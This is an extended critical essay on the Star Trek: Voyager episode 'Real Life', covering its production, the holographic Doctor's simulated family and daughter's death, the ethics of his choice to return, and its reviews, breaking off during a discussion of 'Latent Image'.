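# "Real Life" (Star Trek: Voyager, 1997): a holographic doctor, his simulated family and grief

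## The Doctor before 1997 and how the episode was made

The UPN network first showed "Real Life", an episode of the American science-fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*, on 23 April 1997. In the episode, a starship's doctor who is a computer program creates a simulated family to learn what family life is like. A crewmate helps him make the family less perfect. His daughter then suffers a fatal injury, and he has to decide whether to stay with her while she dies.

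### An emergency program in permanent service

*Voyager* began on 16 January 1995 with "Caretaker", a two-hour episode that leaves the ship more than 70,000 light-years from home (SFX, 2020). The series follows the crew's seven-year journey back to Earth from this region, the Delta Quadrant. The ship's chief medical officer and his nurse die in the first episode. With no port where they can find a replacement, the crew must rely on the Emergency Medical Hologram, a program that Starfleet, the service the ship belongs to, installs in sickbay for times when the regular doctor is hurt or needs help.

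In *Star Trek*, a hologram is a computer-controlled figure of light and force fields, solid enough to hold a scalpel. According to Memory Alpha, the fan-written encyclopedia of the franchise, engineers designed the medical hologram on Voyager to run for at most 1,500 hours, or about two months without a break. It could treat any known injury and had very little personality. Its designer, Lewis Zimmerman, gave it his own face, but Starfleet gave it no name, and the crew came to call him the Doctor. For more than two seasons he could exist only in sickbay and the few other rooms with holographic projectors. Early in the third season, in "Future's End", he acquired a portable emitter that let him walk around the ship.

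Robert Picardo, who plays the Doctor, nearly passed on the part. The casting notice described a computer program that was "colorless, humorless", and he told StarTrek.com in *Voyager's Caretaker* (2022) that it sounded like an automaton, so he asked to read for a different role. Once cast, he understood the character's arc as becoming more like a person, so he made the Doctor visibly artificial at first, with his shoulders forced back and medical facts delivered at speed without a pause or an "um". He hesitated only when the Doctor faced human behaviour he did not understand. Picardo also recalled that for three seasons the storylines about entitlement, meaning what a crew member who is not organic should be granted, centred on the Doctor. The crew were slow to grant him that standing. Keith DeCandido, who reviewed the whole series for the website Tor.com, remarks in his *Star Trek: Voyager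 Rewatch* of "Life Line" (2021) on the reluctance of the captain, Kathryn Janeway, to treat the Doctor like a person in the early seasons. The main exception was Kes, a young alien who trained under him as a medical assistant, though Picardo thought she was really the mentor because she developed the Doctor's humanity.

### Holograms with minds and holograms without

The Doctor's family lives on the holodeck, a room that produces simulated places and people. Visitors can touch the objects and talk with the people. The crew use it mostly for recreation and treat the simulated people as part of the scenery. A user can freeze a character in mid-sentence, rewrite its temperament or delete it. The crew normally don't think this is cruel, because they don't presume that the character experiences anything. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Real Life (Review)* compares the holodeck to a giant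 mirror, with little in it beyond what the programmer brings to it.

The Doctor is made of the same light and force fields, but the series treats him as somebody, which involves both sentience and personhood. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or joy. Personhood is the standing of a being that has rights and whose interests count for their own sake. A being can have one without the other, at least in the eyes of those around it. This was roughly the Doctor's position in his first years aboard, when the scripts gave him hurt feelings and attachments but his captain was still inclined to regard him as equipment.

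*Voyager* offers no test for telling a hologram with a mind from a simulated character that only behaves as if it had one. In practice, the difference shows in whose feelings the audience is meant to take seriously. Before *Voyager*, *Star Trek* had already established that a holodeck character could develop a mind, and that the holodeck's users might not expect it. When Picardo took the role, someone told him that the Doctor had a forerunner in Professor Moriarty, from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Moriarty starts out in a 1988 episode as an ordinary simulated character, the villain in a Sherlock Holmes game, and becomes aware of what he is.

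Two of the Doctor's early episodes touch on this distinction. In "Heroes and Demons" (1995), he enters a holodeck version of *Beowulf* under the name Schweitzer, and a simulated warrior called Freya dies defending him, with that name as her last word. When Janeway later wants to put a name on his commendation, he will no longer use Schweitzer because the memory is too painful, according to DeCandido's review of the episode (2020). Nothing in that account suggests that Freya was more than a simulated character. The Doctor's grief anticipates the situation in "Real Life" by two years, because the audience believes in him but has been given no reason to believe in the hologram he mourns.

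In "Projections", also from 1995, the Doctor comes to doubt what he himself is. During a malfunction he meets the engineer Reginald Barclay, who insists that the Doctor is really the human Zimmerman and that *Voyager* is the simulation. A second figure then tells him that he is a hologram after all, caught in a feedback loop on the holodeck, and that his pain is a reaction to his failing memory circuits. DeCandido's review of "Projections" (2020) describes the two stories as so similar that the Doctor cannot choose between them. Barclay also introduces Kes as Zimmerman's wife, and the Doctor cannot tell from his own experience which of his attachments are real.

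By 1997 he had also tried several times to become more than his program. In "Lifesigns" (26 February 1996), he treats Danara Pel, a physician dying of a disease that ravages her species, by moving her consciousness into a healthy holographic body while he works on the real one. He falls in love with her and needs coaching from Kes and the ship's pilot, Tom Paris, to understand his feelings. When Pel sabotages her own treatment because she cannot bear to return to her scarred body, he persuades her to live. A year later, in "Darkling" (19 February 1997), he tries to improve himself by interviewing holodeck recreations of people he admires, among them Gandhi and Lord Byron, and copying parts of their personalities into his program. DeCandido's review of "Darkling" also lists Socrates, Marie Curie and Leonardo da Vinci. He copies their darker traits too, and these combine into a second personality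 that paralyses the engineer B'Elanna Torres, pushes a man off a cliff and then jumps from one with Kes. The crew beam both to safety and restore him.

"Real Life" aired nine weeks after "Darkling" and borrows from both earlier stories. The Doctor is supposed to learn from other people, as in "Lifesigns", but he starts by ordering what he wants from a computer, as in "Darkling". Near the start, Torres checks his systems because of all the tinkering he has been doing, which Memory Alpha interprets as a small reference to the earlier accident.

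### From a failed application to a finished script

The idea for the episode came from outside the show. The *Star Trek* series of the 1990s listened to story pitches from writers without agents. In *Pitching for Star Trek*, Lucy Snyder, who got a pitch session through a university scriptwriting class, calls this extremely unusual for television. Jeri Taylor arranged Snyder's session. Taylor had created *Voyager* with Rick Berman and Michael Piller and, according to the Television Academy's *Jeri Taylor*, ran it until the end of its fourth season. She gave a similar opportunity to Harry "Doc" Kloor, a scientist who earned doctorates in physics and chemistry simultaneously at Purdue University.

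Kloor had applied for a Writers Guild of America internship with *Star Trek*. Joseph Di Lella (2002), in *Do You Have What It Takes To Write For Star Trek?*, reports that Taylor wrote back that he was the most qualified person ever to apply, but that he did not meet the Guild's basic requirements. Di Lella lists these as being over forty, "of ethnic descent" and female. Applicants almost certainly did not have to meet all three, since the same article mentions a man, Jimmy Diggs, who held such an internship. Taylor offered Kloor a pitch session instead. He drove to her office at Paramount Studios, pitched an idea and sold it. Di Lella was sympathetic to Kloor, having shared convention panels and completed a book proposal with him, so the anecdote probably comes from Kloor.

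The m0vie blog and Memory Alpha both take the story Kloor sold that day to be "Real Life", and the dates fit, though Di Lella does not name it. In *Writing For Star Trek Part VIII*, Di Lella (2003) lists "Real Life" as one of Kloor's stories, with "The Raven", "Scientific Method" and "Drone", and it is the earliest of the four.

It is harder to say how much of the finished episode Kloor had in mind. The credits give him the story and Taylor the teleplay, which is the full script with its scenes and dialogue. A pitch could change a great deal before it became a teleplay. According to Di Lella, "Drone" began with Paris crash-landing and nearly losing an arm, and after about seven versions it had become a story in which the Doctor is one of two parents to a fast-growing child. Di Lella doesn't compare the pitch for "Real Life" with the finished episode, so the daughter's death could have been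 Kloor's idea or Taylor's.

Taylor wrote the script quickly. Memory Alpha dates the first draft to 7 January 1997 and the final draft to 15 January, and Indiana University's guide to her papers, the Lilly Library's *Taylor, J. mss., 1975-1996*, confirms the second date. Filming took eight working days, from 17 to 28 January, according to Memory Alpha. The season's scripts followed one another closely, so this pace was not a sign of trouble. The library's list dates the previous episode's final script to 6 January, the day before Taylor's first draft, and the next episode's to 23 January, while "Real Life" was still filming. The final script of "Darkling" dates from 3 December 1996, so the writers had finished a story about one failed attempt to improve the Doctor about five weeks before Taylor drafted the next.

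The script contains some private jokes. According to the reference book *Delta Quadrant*, cited by Memory Alpha, the Doctor's name at home, Kenneth, refers to the co-producer Kenneth Biller, who had written "Lifesigns". The stage directions use "Zimmer in" and "Zimmer out" for the Doctor appearing and vanishing, a reference to his fictional designer.

### Directing a situation comedy that turns into a death

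The director, Anson Williams, was new to *Star Trek*. American audiences knew him as an actor in *Happy Days*, a long-running sitcom about family life in the 1950s, but Taylor hired him for his directing on the underwater adventure series *seaQuest*, which used a lot of visual effects. He told StarTrek.com in *Catching Up with DS9 and Voyager Director, Anson Williams* (2017) that "Real Life" was difficult because its tone kept changing. The family first had to look like the Brady Bunch, the always cheerful household of an early-1970s comedy, then turn dark and nasty, and finally become a real family with a dying child.

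Williams handled the changes partly through camerawork. In an interview transcribed in TrekCore's *Real Life Behind the Scenes*, Picardo said that the first act imitates an old comedy even in how Williams shot and lit it, and he compared the last part to the hospital drama *ER*. Viewers therefore meet Charlene, Jeffrey and Belle as television clichés, which suits characters the Doctor has just assembled from a list of requirements. It also makes the later scenes risky, because viewers have to come to care about the same three characters enough to grieve for them within an hour of television.

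The casting may have helped. Wendy Schaal, who plays Charlene, was an old friend of Picardo's and had already played his wife in two or three other productions. Lindsey Haun, who plays Belle, a girl of about eleven, had also been on *Voyager* before. According to TrekCore, she plays a simulated child in Janeway's gothic holodeck novel in three earlier episodes. Viewers had not been asked to think about that child's inner life.

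In the episode's second story, Paris flies a shuttle into a kind of tornado in space. The sequence needed about twenty effects shots. The producer Peter Lauritson told *Star Trek Monthly*, as quoted by Memory Alpha, that such a sequence could not have been made on a television schedule ten years earlier.

### What Taylor meant the episode to do

In an interview for the third-season DVD release, as transcribed by TrekCore, Taylor said that everyone on the staff wanted to write for the Doctor because his being "a holodeck character" opened up so many possibilities. She saw having a family as part of his "quest for humanity", and the episode as a way of allowing "a soulless character to develop those elements" that people hold dear and to explore the joy and anguish of family life. She gave the interview after the episode was finished, so it is weaker evidence of what she intended in January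 1997 than a memo from that month would be.

"Soulless" is a strong word for this character, and "if you will" suggests that Taylor knew it. It implies that the Doctor at first lacks something essential that humans have, and that he can get it by living as they do. TrekCore's *Real Life*, a short synopsis, similarly says that he creates the family to experience "what it means to be organic". But the series had already shown him giving up a name out of grief and falling in love with a patient. If those episodes count, by 1997 he was inexperienced rather than soulless.

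The word "anguish" is also a problem, because a program that feels nothing can only act out suffering over a dying child. For the plan to work, the Doctor must already be sentient when he first enters his simulated home, and he must develop something else there, perhaps sympathy or the ability to bear pain he cannot treat. Taylor's statement does not distinguish sentience from what he develops later. She also calls him "a holodeck character", which puts him, presumably without her meaning to, in the same category as his wife and children, and she gives no reason why he can grow a soul but Belle could not.

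## The simulated family and the argument for facing the daughter's death

### A household made to order

The episode opens in a spotless modern house. Charlene, Jeffrey and Belle hurry downstairs in unison and line up by the front door, where Charlene inspects the children's fingernails and shoes. The children argue very politely about whose turn it is to greet their father first, and Belle gives way. The Doctor appears with a briefcase and a coffee, which he praises. He hears that Belle expects an A in her history test and would like to do some algebra with him later, then goes to work. He materialises in sickbay and tells Kes that the family is everything he could have hoped for.

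The Doctor has a professional reason for simulating a family. The crew left their own families behind, and he wants a feel for family life so that he can relate to them better, as Kes explains in Jim Wright's scene-by-scene review of "Real Life" (1997). Kes and Torres are curious, so he invites them to dinner.

At the table, Charlene says she took a course in continental cuisine so that she could make new dishes for "Kenneth", as she calls the Doctor. She describes him as just about the most wonderful husband and father in the quadrant. The children begin to agree in chorus, and Torres freezes all three family members mid-word. According to Memory Alpha's record of the dialogue, Torres tells the Doctor that "no one has a family like this" and that he won't learn anything from living with "lollipops". She offers to make the program more realistic.

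In a line quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review, the Doctor says that he gave the computer his requirements for a wife and children, and that his tastes would be the same if he were choosing a real wife. This defence is better than it looks, because people do choose partners by taste. But somebody who marries a well-read, even-tempered woman doesn't also get to decide what she will think of him after a bad day, and the Doctor has in effect specified that too. Nothing goes wrong in the house because he didn't ask for any problems. Picardo told *Star Trek Monthly* that the family at this stage are "mindless sycophants" and projections of the Doctor's own ego.

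### What Torres changed

Torres adds randomised behavioural algorithms to the program. Until then, the characters did what the Doctor's requirements implied. Now their behaviour is partly random, and he can't fully predict it. In Wright's account she randomises events as well as people, so nobody aboard decides that Belle should later have an accident. Torres only makes events possible that the Doctor did not plan, apparently without any limit on how bad they can be.

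Kes has doubts about this. Wright connects them with an earlier experiment, in which the Doctor gave himself a simulated flu to find out how patients feel. Kes lengthened it without telling him. He was smug about the illness while he knew when it would end, and he panicked when it went on longer. This time he assures her that he has a full database of paediatric care and child development and some experience of romance, and says he expects no problem he can't handle.

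The Doctor comes home to a cluttered house where nobody greets him and loud Klingon music is playing upstairs. Klingons are a warrior people in *Star Trek*, and Torres is half Klingon. Charlene can't listen to his stories about work because she is late for a speech at an embassy, and it is his night to cook. Belle can't find her mallet for parrises squares, a rough sport that children and adults play in the series, and complains that he isn't helping. Two Klingon teenagers ask for Jeffrey. The Doctor tells them that Jeffrey is doing his homework, and they walk past him.

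Picardo saw a third style between the old sitcom of the first act and the *ER* episode at the end. In the DVD interview that Memory Alpha quotes, he said the story becomes a 1990s sitcom "where everybody's dissing dad" after the randomising. The father also has less control in each successive style. In the older comedies, his word usually settles the matter. In a 1990s sitcom, the family can mock him, but their problems are generally resolved by the following week. In *ER*, a good doctor can do everything right and still lose the patient.

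### From the family meeting to the hospital

The Doctor can no longer decide how his family will behave, so he tries to treat them like patients. He tells Paris that he has analysed the situation and found a solution. Paris doubts that anyone can diagnose and cure a family, but the Doctor calls a family meeting anyway and hands out written rules. He has moved Charlene's lecture nights without asking her, put Belle on her sports club's second team and forbidden Jeffrey to see his Klingon friends. He explains that everyone has to make sacrifices. When Jeffrey asks what the Doctor's are, he offers to cook on the nights when Charlene lectures, which he already does.

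Charlene and Jeffrey walk out. Belle stays and tells her father that he has made a mess of things. She asks how the new timetable helps, and he admits he is worried that she will get hurt, because she has been playing against children two or three years older. She thinks about it and agrees to play on the second team. Then she tells him that she loves him even if he did make a mess.

Wright sees this as the first good moment of the Doctor's family life since Torres's changes, because Belle agreed freely. The original Belle would have agreed too, but only because he had ordered an agreeable daughter. Strictly speaking, randomness makes her unpredictable but not free, and whether anyone is there to choose is a separate question. For the Doctor, though, the difference is large, because he has received affection he did not arrange, just after giving her a good reason to withhold it.

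It doesn't make him braver about the rest of the family. He can't concentrate in sickbay, and he admits to Kes that he is afraid to go home because they may not want him there. He is avoiding his family by staying at work, as a human father might. Kes persuades him to take the day off.

The Doctor finds Jeffrey in the living room with the two Klingons and a dagger. They try to pass it off as an ordinary ceremonial knife, but he recognises a kut'luch, which a young Klingon uses to draw blood for the first time on the way to becoming a warrior. Jeffrey means to use it himself. The Doctor throws the friends out. When Jeffrey protests that the ritual is only another culture's custom, his father answers that anyone living in his house will live by his rules. "Then I won't live here," Jeffrey says, and leaves. Several critics have objected to what these scenes imply about fathers and foreigners.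 In the plot, the scenes leave the Doctor with one child who still wants him.

Charlene calls almost at once. Belle has suffered a severe brain injury in a parrises squares match. If she kept her promise, she was playing with children nearer her own age, as he had required for her safety. The Doctor operates for three hours with a simulated colleague but can't reverse the damage. Charlene refuses to believe him and leaves to get a second opinion. Belle then wakes, unable to see or feel her legs, and calls for her father. He orders the computer to end the program, and the hospital disappears around him.

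### The power to leave

The Doctor can cancel his family, which human parents can't do. Wright calls this ability the only real innovation in the story, though he adds that people abandon their families all the time, through work, drugs, suicide or denial. The Doctor's case differs from theirs because everything in the hospital stops when he leaves, so Belle doesn't go on dying without him as a human child would. If she is only a simulated character, nobody is waiting for him. He can also return to the exact second at which he left, while a human parent who misses a child's death can't go back.

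The Doctor was once subject to this kind of power himself. According to Memory Alpha, anyone in the crew could activate or deactivate him without his consent during his first weeks aboard. He keeps the same power over Charlene, Jeffrey and Belle even after he can no longer predict them. He could have frozen Jeffrey in mid-sentence at any point in the quarrels, as Torres did at dinner, but he uses the power only when he faces a situation he can neither treat nor bear.

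The Doctor can end the program, but that removes only the family, not his grief. He tells Kes brightly that the family is fine, that he has learned what he wanted and that he has no further use for the program, but she can tell that something is wrong. Somebody would have to delete his memories to remove the grief. His crewmates do that in a later story, after he can save only one of two patients and the other dies. According to the Tor.com review *Latent Image* (2021), Janeway eventually offers to tell him what happened.

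Meanwhile, Voyager has been trying to collect energy from tornado-like disturbances in space, and one of them has pulled in Paris's shuttle. He rides another back out, and the crew beam him, injured, to sickbay just after the Doctor has abandoned the program.

The Doctor shouts at Paris while treating him. He says people who court danger belong in the brig and never think about what their risks do to others. He breaks off when he realises he is talking about Belle. He created his holographic family to improve how he deals with patients, but so far it has made him worse at it. Paris had joked about the family with Torres earlier, but he takes the news of Belle's accident seriously and says he is sorry.

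### Paris's argument and the return to Belle

The Doctor says that he won't go back because he couldn't bear it. Paris replies that everyone on the ship would avoid that kind of pain if they could, but they don't get the choice. Fortunately, says the Doctor, he does. Paris asks whether that is so fortunate, and then makes a case that comes down to four claims:

1. The Doctor created the program to find out what having a family is like, and nobody gets the good times without the bad.
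2. Everyone on Voyager lost people when the ship ended up so far from home, and the pain they share is part of what has made them a family.
3. If the Doctor turns his back on the program, he will always be stuck at this point. He will never say goodbye to Belle or be there for his wife and son, and he will lose their love and support.
4. He will therefore miss the whole point of having a family.

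Paris lets the Doctor conclude for himself that he should go back. The Doctor resumes the program where it stopped. Belle asks whether she is going to die, and he tells her the truth. She says that she won't be scared if he stays. Charlene comes in, followed by Jeffrey, who has taken off his Klingon jewellery and brought his sister's blanket from home. They talk with her until she is sleepy. The Doctor tells her that they are all there and to go to sleep, and she dies. Charlene breaks down and Jeffrey tries to comfort her. The Doctor stands apart for a moment before the three of them draw together.

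The scene is so moving that Paris can seem to have proved more than he did. When he says that good times and bad come together, the Doctor answers, "I fail to see why not." It's a fair reply from someone who, until recently, had a family with only good times in it. Paris could have pointed to the family meeting. Belle's forgiveness meant something because she might have refused it, so a family whose affection is worth having probably does need members who can disappoint each other. That justifies Jeffrey's contempt and Charlene's impatience, but not a fatal brain injury. Mark, in *Mark Watches ‘Voyager’*, admires the writers' commitment to the premise and says that being part of a family entails "strife, conflict, and DEATH". Strife is hard to avoid in any family, but plenty of parents never bury a child. Wright complains that Torres replaced one fantasy with its opposite, a worst case no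 more typical of real life than the perfect family was.

The Doctor had already learned from the possibility of harm when he worried about Belle's older opponents. So although a family in which nobody could come to harm might teach him little, it doesn't follow that Belle had to die.

The comparison with the crew has a different weakness. Paris rightly says only that shared pain brought them together "in part", since they have also spent nearly three years on the same ship, facing the same dangers and heading for the same place, with few chances to leave. Their losses also differ from the Doctor's, since most of the people they miss are presumably alive on the other side of the galaxy. More importantly, nobody took on this loss in order to grow closer. In the first episode, Janeway knowingly destroyed the device that could have sent the ship home, to protect Kes's people, the Ocampa, and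 the rest of the crew had to live with her decision. They may have made something good out of it, but that gives the Doctor no reason to accept a loss he could prevent, and Paris has just conceded that the others would avoid such pain if they could.

Wright also doubts that death reliably unites a family. He calls the idea "the Big Lie of the Very Special Episode", using the American term for an episode of a light series that takes on a grave subject. The StarTrek.com text in TrekCore's *Real Life Synopsis* describes the Doctor drawing comfort from the closeness that the tragedy brings. Viewers see that closeness for a few minutes, and the episode ends without showing how the family copes after Belle's death or whether Jeffrey moves back in.

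Paris's argument is stronger when he warns what leaving would do to the Doctor. The Doctor has just lied to Kes and screamed at a patient, so walking out has plainly not freed him. But "always" is a strong word for a prediction based on a few hours. The warning about goodbye is also less final than it sounds, since the program resumes where the Doctor left it. He could wait a month until he felt able to face Belle. Going back doesn't guarantee that he will get over her death, either. In the 2026 sequel, according to CinemaBlend's *How Star Trek: Starfleet Academy Healed The Doctor's Centuries-Old Trauma From Voyager*, he still feels centuries later as though it happened yesterday. The writers of 1997 couldn't have planned that, but Paris never considers that the grief might last even if the Doctor goes back.

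The Doctor has known how to treat the sick since he was first activated, but by returning to Belle's bedside he learns that when no treatment will help, he can still do something for her by staying and telling her the truth. That is useful knowledge for a physician, and his database had not given it to him. But he might have learned the same thing beside a dying patient he had never met, so it doesn't show that he needed his daughter to die. Paris's argument supports the narrower claim that once the Doctor loves Belle, leaving her has painful consequences of its own, which he can't escape by ending the program.

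### The objection that anyone who could undo it should

SF Debris, an online science fiction reviewer, objected to Paris's speech from his experience as a parent. A reader's comment under the m0vie blog's review quotes him. His own children had nearly died, and he describes watching helplessly as an alarm sounds and a child stops breathing. They survived, which he attributes to luck. Even so, he would undo the experience if he had the power, and he "would begrudge no one who had the power to avoid facing it". He is angriest at the suggestion that such an ordeal builds character.

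Paris never uses that phrase. He talks about goodbyes and comfort, and he is gentle with the Doctor. But the charge fits the family project as a whole. The Doctor created the family to improve himself, Torres changed it so he would learn more, and Paris's final point is that the Doctor will miss the lesson if he stops now. Anyone who has sat beside a child in intensive care could reasonably find that offensive. The comparison with the crew also has a gap, because SF Debris got through his ordeal and still says he would erase it.

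The episode's best answer is that the Doctor does not have the power SF Debris wishes he had had. A parent who wants to undo an accident wants the child to be well, but ending the program would only stop Belle while she is calling for her father, and he would go on knowing that she called. A Slice of Shelf (2013), a review blog, treats the Doctor's choice between taking on this pain and detaching himself from the program as the story's moment of power, because holographic life is real life for him. If so, his loss has already happened by the time Paris speaks to him, and he can only choose whether to face it at her bedside or alone in sickbay. At her bedside he can at least comfort her, and Charlene and Jeffrey can comfort him.

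This is a good reason to go back rather than stay away, but it doesn't address another option, which neither man mentions. Belle's injury is incurable only because the program made it so, and Torres has already shown that a user can rewrite the program. The Doctor could ask her to change the injury to a concussion. A father who cancels every misfortune may soon be living with lollipops again, but healing Belle would not dictate her opinions or her affections. The Doctor has just spent three hours in surgery trying to heal her, and if success there would not have spoiled the family, it is hard to see why changing the program would.

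The remaining reason to let Belle die is that the crew can't rewrite their own losses, and the Doctor wanted to understand what they live with. Someone who regards her as a training exercise could accept that reason, but a father could hardly let his daughter die for the sake of his own education. The Doctor goes back because he has come to regard Belle as his daughter.

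## Reviews of the episode and the Doctor's later story, 1997 to 2025

About 4.4 million American homes watched "Real Life" on its first night, a 7 per cent share of the audience, according to Memory Alpha. Scores in print ranged from three stars out of four in *Cinefantastique* to zero out of ten in the unauthorised guide *Delta Quadrant*. *Star Trek Monthly* gave it two out of five, a grade it called "Impulse Power only", after the slower of a starship's two kinds of engine.

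### The first reviews and the cast

Jim Wright's review was online within four days of the broadcast, and it helps explain why the episode's scores varied so much. Wright cried at Belle's death and was furious about it. He thought writers could make almost anyone cry by killing a child slowly enough for a quarrelling family to gather round the bed, and he disliked what he called "Drama by the Numbers". He had no complaint about the acting, praised Picardo and Robert Duncan McNeill, who plays Paris, and found Belle endearing. He wondered whether he hated the episode for the wrong reason, because it had a point about unrealistic expectations of family life. After nearly refusing to rate it, he gave it 7.75 out of 10.

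Wright also guessed that men and women would disagree about the episode, since every man he had spoken to was outraged and every woman loved it. Readers who didn't fit the pattern wrote in, and he withdrew the theory in an addendum.

The cast were happier with the episode. At the end of the third season, Picardo told *Star Trek Monthly* that this was "certainly the most emotional situation" the Doctor had ever been in. That seems right, since Freya's death in the *Beowulf* program was quick and Danara Pel survived. McNeill told *Cinefantastique* that *Star Trek* is at its strongest when it doesn't back away from a story's emotions, and he liked an ending that "didn't give you any simple answers". The last scene gives none, since nobody finds a cure, but the scene before it comes closer to one when McNeill's own character tells the Doctor what families are for and the Doctor promptly takes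 his advice.

### A better reputation among holodeck stories

The episode later did well in lists of the best holodeck stories. Syfy ranked it sixth in the whole franchise in October 2016, and the entertainment site CBR ranked it tenth in January 2019. Ian Goodwillie put it first in WhatCulture's list of the ten best *Star Trek* holodeck episodes. He regards giving an artificial life form "a truly human moment" as a hallmark of the franchise, and he thought this one played out all too realistically, nearly the opposite of Wright's complaint. Another WhatCulture list, *Star Trek: 15 Best Holodeck Moments*, ranks it 14th and credits it with humanising the Doctor far more effectively than "Darkling" had.

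These rankings compare "Real Life" only with other holodeck episodes. Many of those are costume adventures or stories about a malfunction, so a story about a dying child stands out. Its sixth place is compatible with a middling rank among the hundreds of *Star Trek* episodes.

Keith DeCandido, who considered the episode alongside the rest of its season, was less impressed. His September 2020 overview of *Voyager*'s third season lists "Real Life" among the "wacky holodeck adventures", and the one moment he picks out from it is Paris teasing Torres about her Klingon romance novel. He gave the season 5 out of 10. He thought its biggest problem was that hardly any of the characters moved forward, except in who was dating whom. If that includes the Doctor, his daughter's death in this April episode had not changed him by the end of the season in May. The *Star Trek* novelist Christopher L. Bennett,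 commenting under the overview, agreed that most of the crew stagnated but made an exception for the Doctor, who still had so much to learn.

Mark Oshiro, who reviews series on Mark Watches episode by episode as he first sees them, had hoped for a comedy and for half an hour thought he was getting one. He found the randomised household one of the funniest things *Voyager* had done. Belle's death shocked him, although he knew throughout that he was watching a holodeck program. He writes that her not being "real" doesn't make the experience any less real.

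### Darren Mooney's case against the episode

Darren Mooney's December 2016 review on the m0vie blog was the most thorough attack on the episode. Mooney liked the premise and thought the opening promised to criticize an old idea of the family, in which a wife and children are accessories to a successful man. After the quarrel at the family meeting, he expected a story about a father who learns to compromise.

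Instead, Mooney argues, events keep proving the father right. The Doctor distrusts Jeffrey's Klingon friends, and they are helping the boy prepare to stab someone. He thinks parrises squares is too dangerous for Belle, and it kills her. By the end, Jeffrey has taken off his Klingon jewellery and the family has gathered around the man they defied. An earlier review, *The Doctor's Lessons With Family Are Not Quite Enough* (2012), had already called it somewhat ridiculous that 1950s values were still an ideal in the 24th century. Mooney's criticism is more serious, because he thinks the writers mock those values in the first act and then vindicate them.

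He overstates one part of this when he writes that Belle dies because she refuses to listen to her father's concerns. She had agreed to the Doctor's new timetable. If Wright guessed correctly that the accident happened on one of the days it set for her, the Doctor was right that the sport was dangerous but wrong to think his plan would protect her. He also botches the family meeting.

The case is much stronger on the Klingons. The Doctor calls them a bad influence and prone to violence, and asks Jeffrey, "Why don't you find some nice Vulcan friends?" A father could reasonably forbid a stabbing, but at that point all the Doctor has against the two Klingons is loud music, late nights and bad manners. Mooney objects that the writers gave the Doctor a prejudice and then had the plot confirm it. He connects the dagger with American scares of the 1990s about gang initiations, and Jeffrey's music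 with the panic over white children listening to rap. He also quotes the critic Harvey Cormier, who found the franchise's dark-skinned Klingons, with their supposed genetic tendency to hostility, an unappealing allegory of Black and brown people. Mooney notes that the station's commander in *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* makes a similar argument against his son's alien friend, but that the show at least challenges him.

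Two details in Memory Alpha support him. These boys were the first Klingons *Voyager* had shown since an early episode in which aliens split Torres into a human and a Klingon. *The Next Generation* had established the kut'luch as an assassin's ceremonial weapon, so the writers seem to have made up the coming-of-age ritual for this plot.

*Voyager* later told a similar story from the Klingon child's side. In "Lineage" (2001), Torres remembers telling her human father that if he couldn't stand living with two Klingons, he should leave. According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* review of "Lineage", he left twelve days later. Torres is now pregnant, and the memory makes her afraid that Paris will leave too. Star Trek Fan Companion's *Voyager 3x22 "Real Life"* (2017) praises the link between her broken home and the Doctor's Klingon-loving son, but points out that nobody in the 1997 episode comments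 on what his Klingon friends would mean to her. The omission is strange because she rewrote the program herself.

Mooney's complaint about Belle's death resembles Wright's. He said that Belle's defining trait is being adorable and that viewers know even less about her than about her mother and brother. He also found the dialogue clumsy, especially when the Doctor rails at Paris about people who take risks. The space tornado bored him, and he found it absurd that Paris risks his life for energy because he is sick of casserole while the Doctor runs a simulated household on the holodeck. Wright had liked the casserole scene because it recalled how short of supplies the ship is, and he thought the two plots fitted together well.

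Several people replied to Mooney that the episode had moved them. One had cried over it in their early twenties and cried twice as hard on seeing it again as a parent of two young boys. This viewer had thanked Picardo in person and said the actor counted the episode among his favourites. Another conceded that the emotion was unearned and the story conservative, but was still touched by a caring physician practising being a father. Mooney answered them kindly but didn't change his mind.

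Crying at a scene doesn't show whether it is manipulative, since Wright cried too. The parent's second viewing is better evidence in the episode's favour. This viewer already knew that Belle would die, so her death couldn't come as a surprise, yet the scene was more painful than before, presumably because the viewer now had a child. But parents don't all judge the episode the same way, as SF Debris's objection to Paris's speech shows.

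### Becoming human by having a family

Mooney also places the episode in a longer pattern, drawing on David Greven's book *Gender and Sexuality in Star Trek*. Greven observes that the Doctor becomes more human by going through the stages of a conventional heterosexual man's life. He falls in love, has a family, and finally confronts his own "father". That confrontation comes in "Life Line" (2000), when he travels to treat his dying designer, Lewis Zimmerman. Zimmerman doesn't want his help and, according to DeCandido's *Star Trek* review of "Life Line", tampers with the Doctor's medical scanner so that it identifies the patient as a Vulcan marsupial.

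Greven thinks this does more than endorse the conventional life. Most people take marriage and children for granted as part of adulthood, but for the Doctor each is momentous and alien. Viewers therefore see the routine as strange, an effect Greven considers subversive. Mooney accepts the pattern but thinks "Real Life" is an ordinary story about why a man should have a wife and two children. He compares the Doctor with Spock and with Data, the android in *The Next Generation*, who both try romance and largely decide that it isn't for them. The Doctor never decides that, but Freya dies, Pel has to leave, and a later crewmate doesn't return his love.

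Greven's reading fits the opening very well, because a family lined up for inspection at the front door makes domestic happiness look bizarre. Mooney's fits better after the accident. The Doctor tries once to give up family life, and Paris talks him out of it. Admittedly, the Doctor is trying to escape pain at that moment and has not thought about whether he wants to be a husband. But neither man suggests that the Doctor could live a full life without being one.

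### The family that nobody mentioned again

Mooney's last criticism is that the episode's events did not matter afterwards. Paris persuades the Doctor to go back partly so that he can support his wife and son, but *Voyager* ran for four more seasons without mentioning Charlene, Jeffrey or Belle again. Mooney concludes that the Doctor had to stand by his family only "until the credits roll", and suggests that he may have deleted them to make room for a hobby.

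The season generally worked this way. DeCandido cites "The Swarm", in which the Doctor loses all his memories and is back to normal a week later, with one passing reference to what happened. The silence about Belle is therefore better evidence of how American television was made in 1997 than of whether a man like the Doctor would forget her. It still weakens Paris's argument, because in four more seasons viewers never see the Doctor receive the support he was promised.

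Star Trek Fan Companion takes the opposite view. The reviewer assumes that the Doctor quit the program but says this doesn't lessen the episode, which was his first step towards "Latent Image" and "Author, Author". The argument has some merit, since a person can change without talking about the reason, but it holds only if those two episodes show a Doctor changed by grief.

### "Latent Image" (1999)

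In "Latent Image", the Doctor discovers that he once operated on Ensign Harry Kim and that Janeway had his memories of it deleted. Some eighteen months earlier, an alien had shot Kim and another young officer, Ahni Jetal. DeCandido's *Latent Image* review explains that the two had equal chances, but there was only one doctor, and the time it took to save either would kill the other. The Doctor saved Kim, then came to suspect that he had done so because Kim was his friend. Janeway stepped in after he had gone over the choice again and again until he could no longer function.

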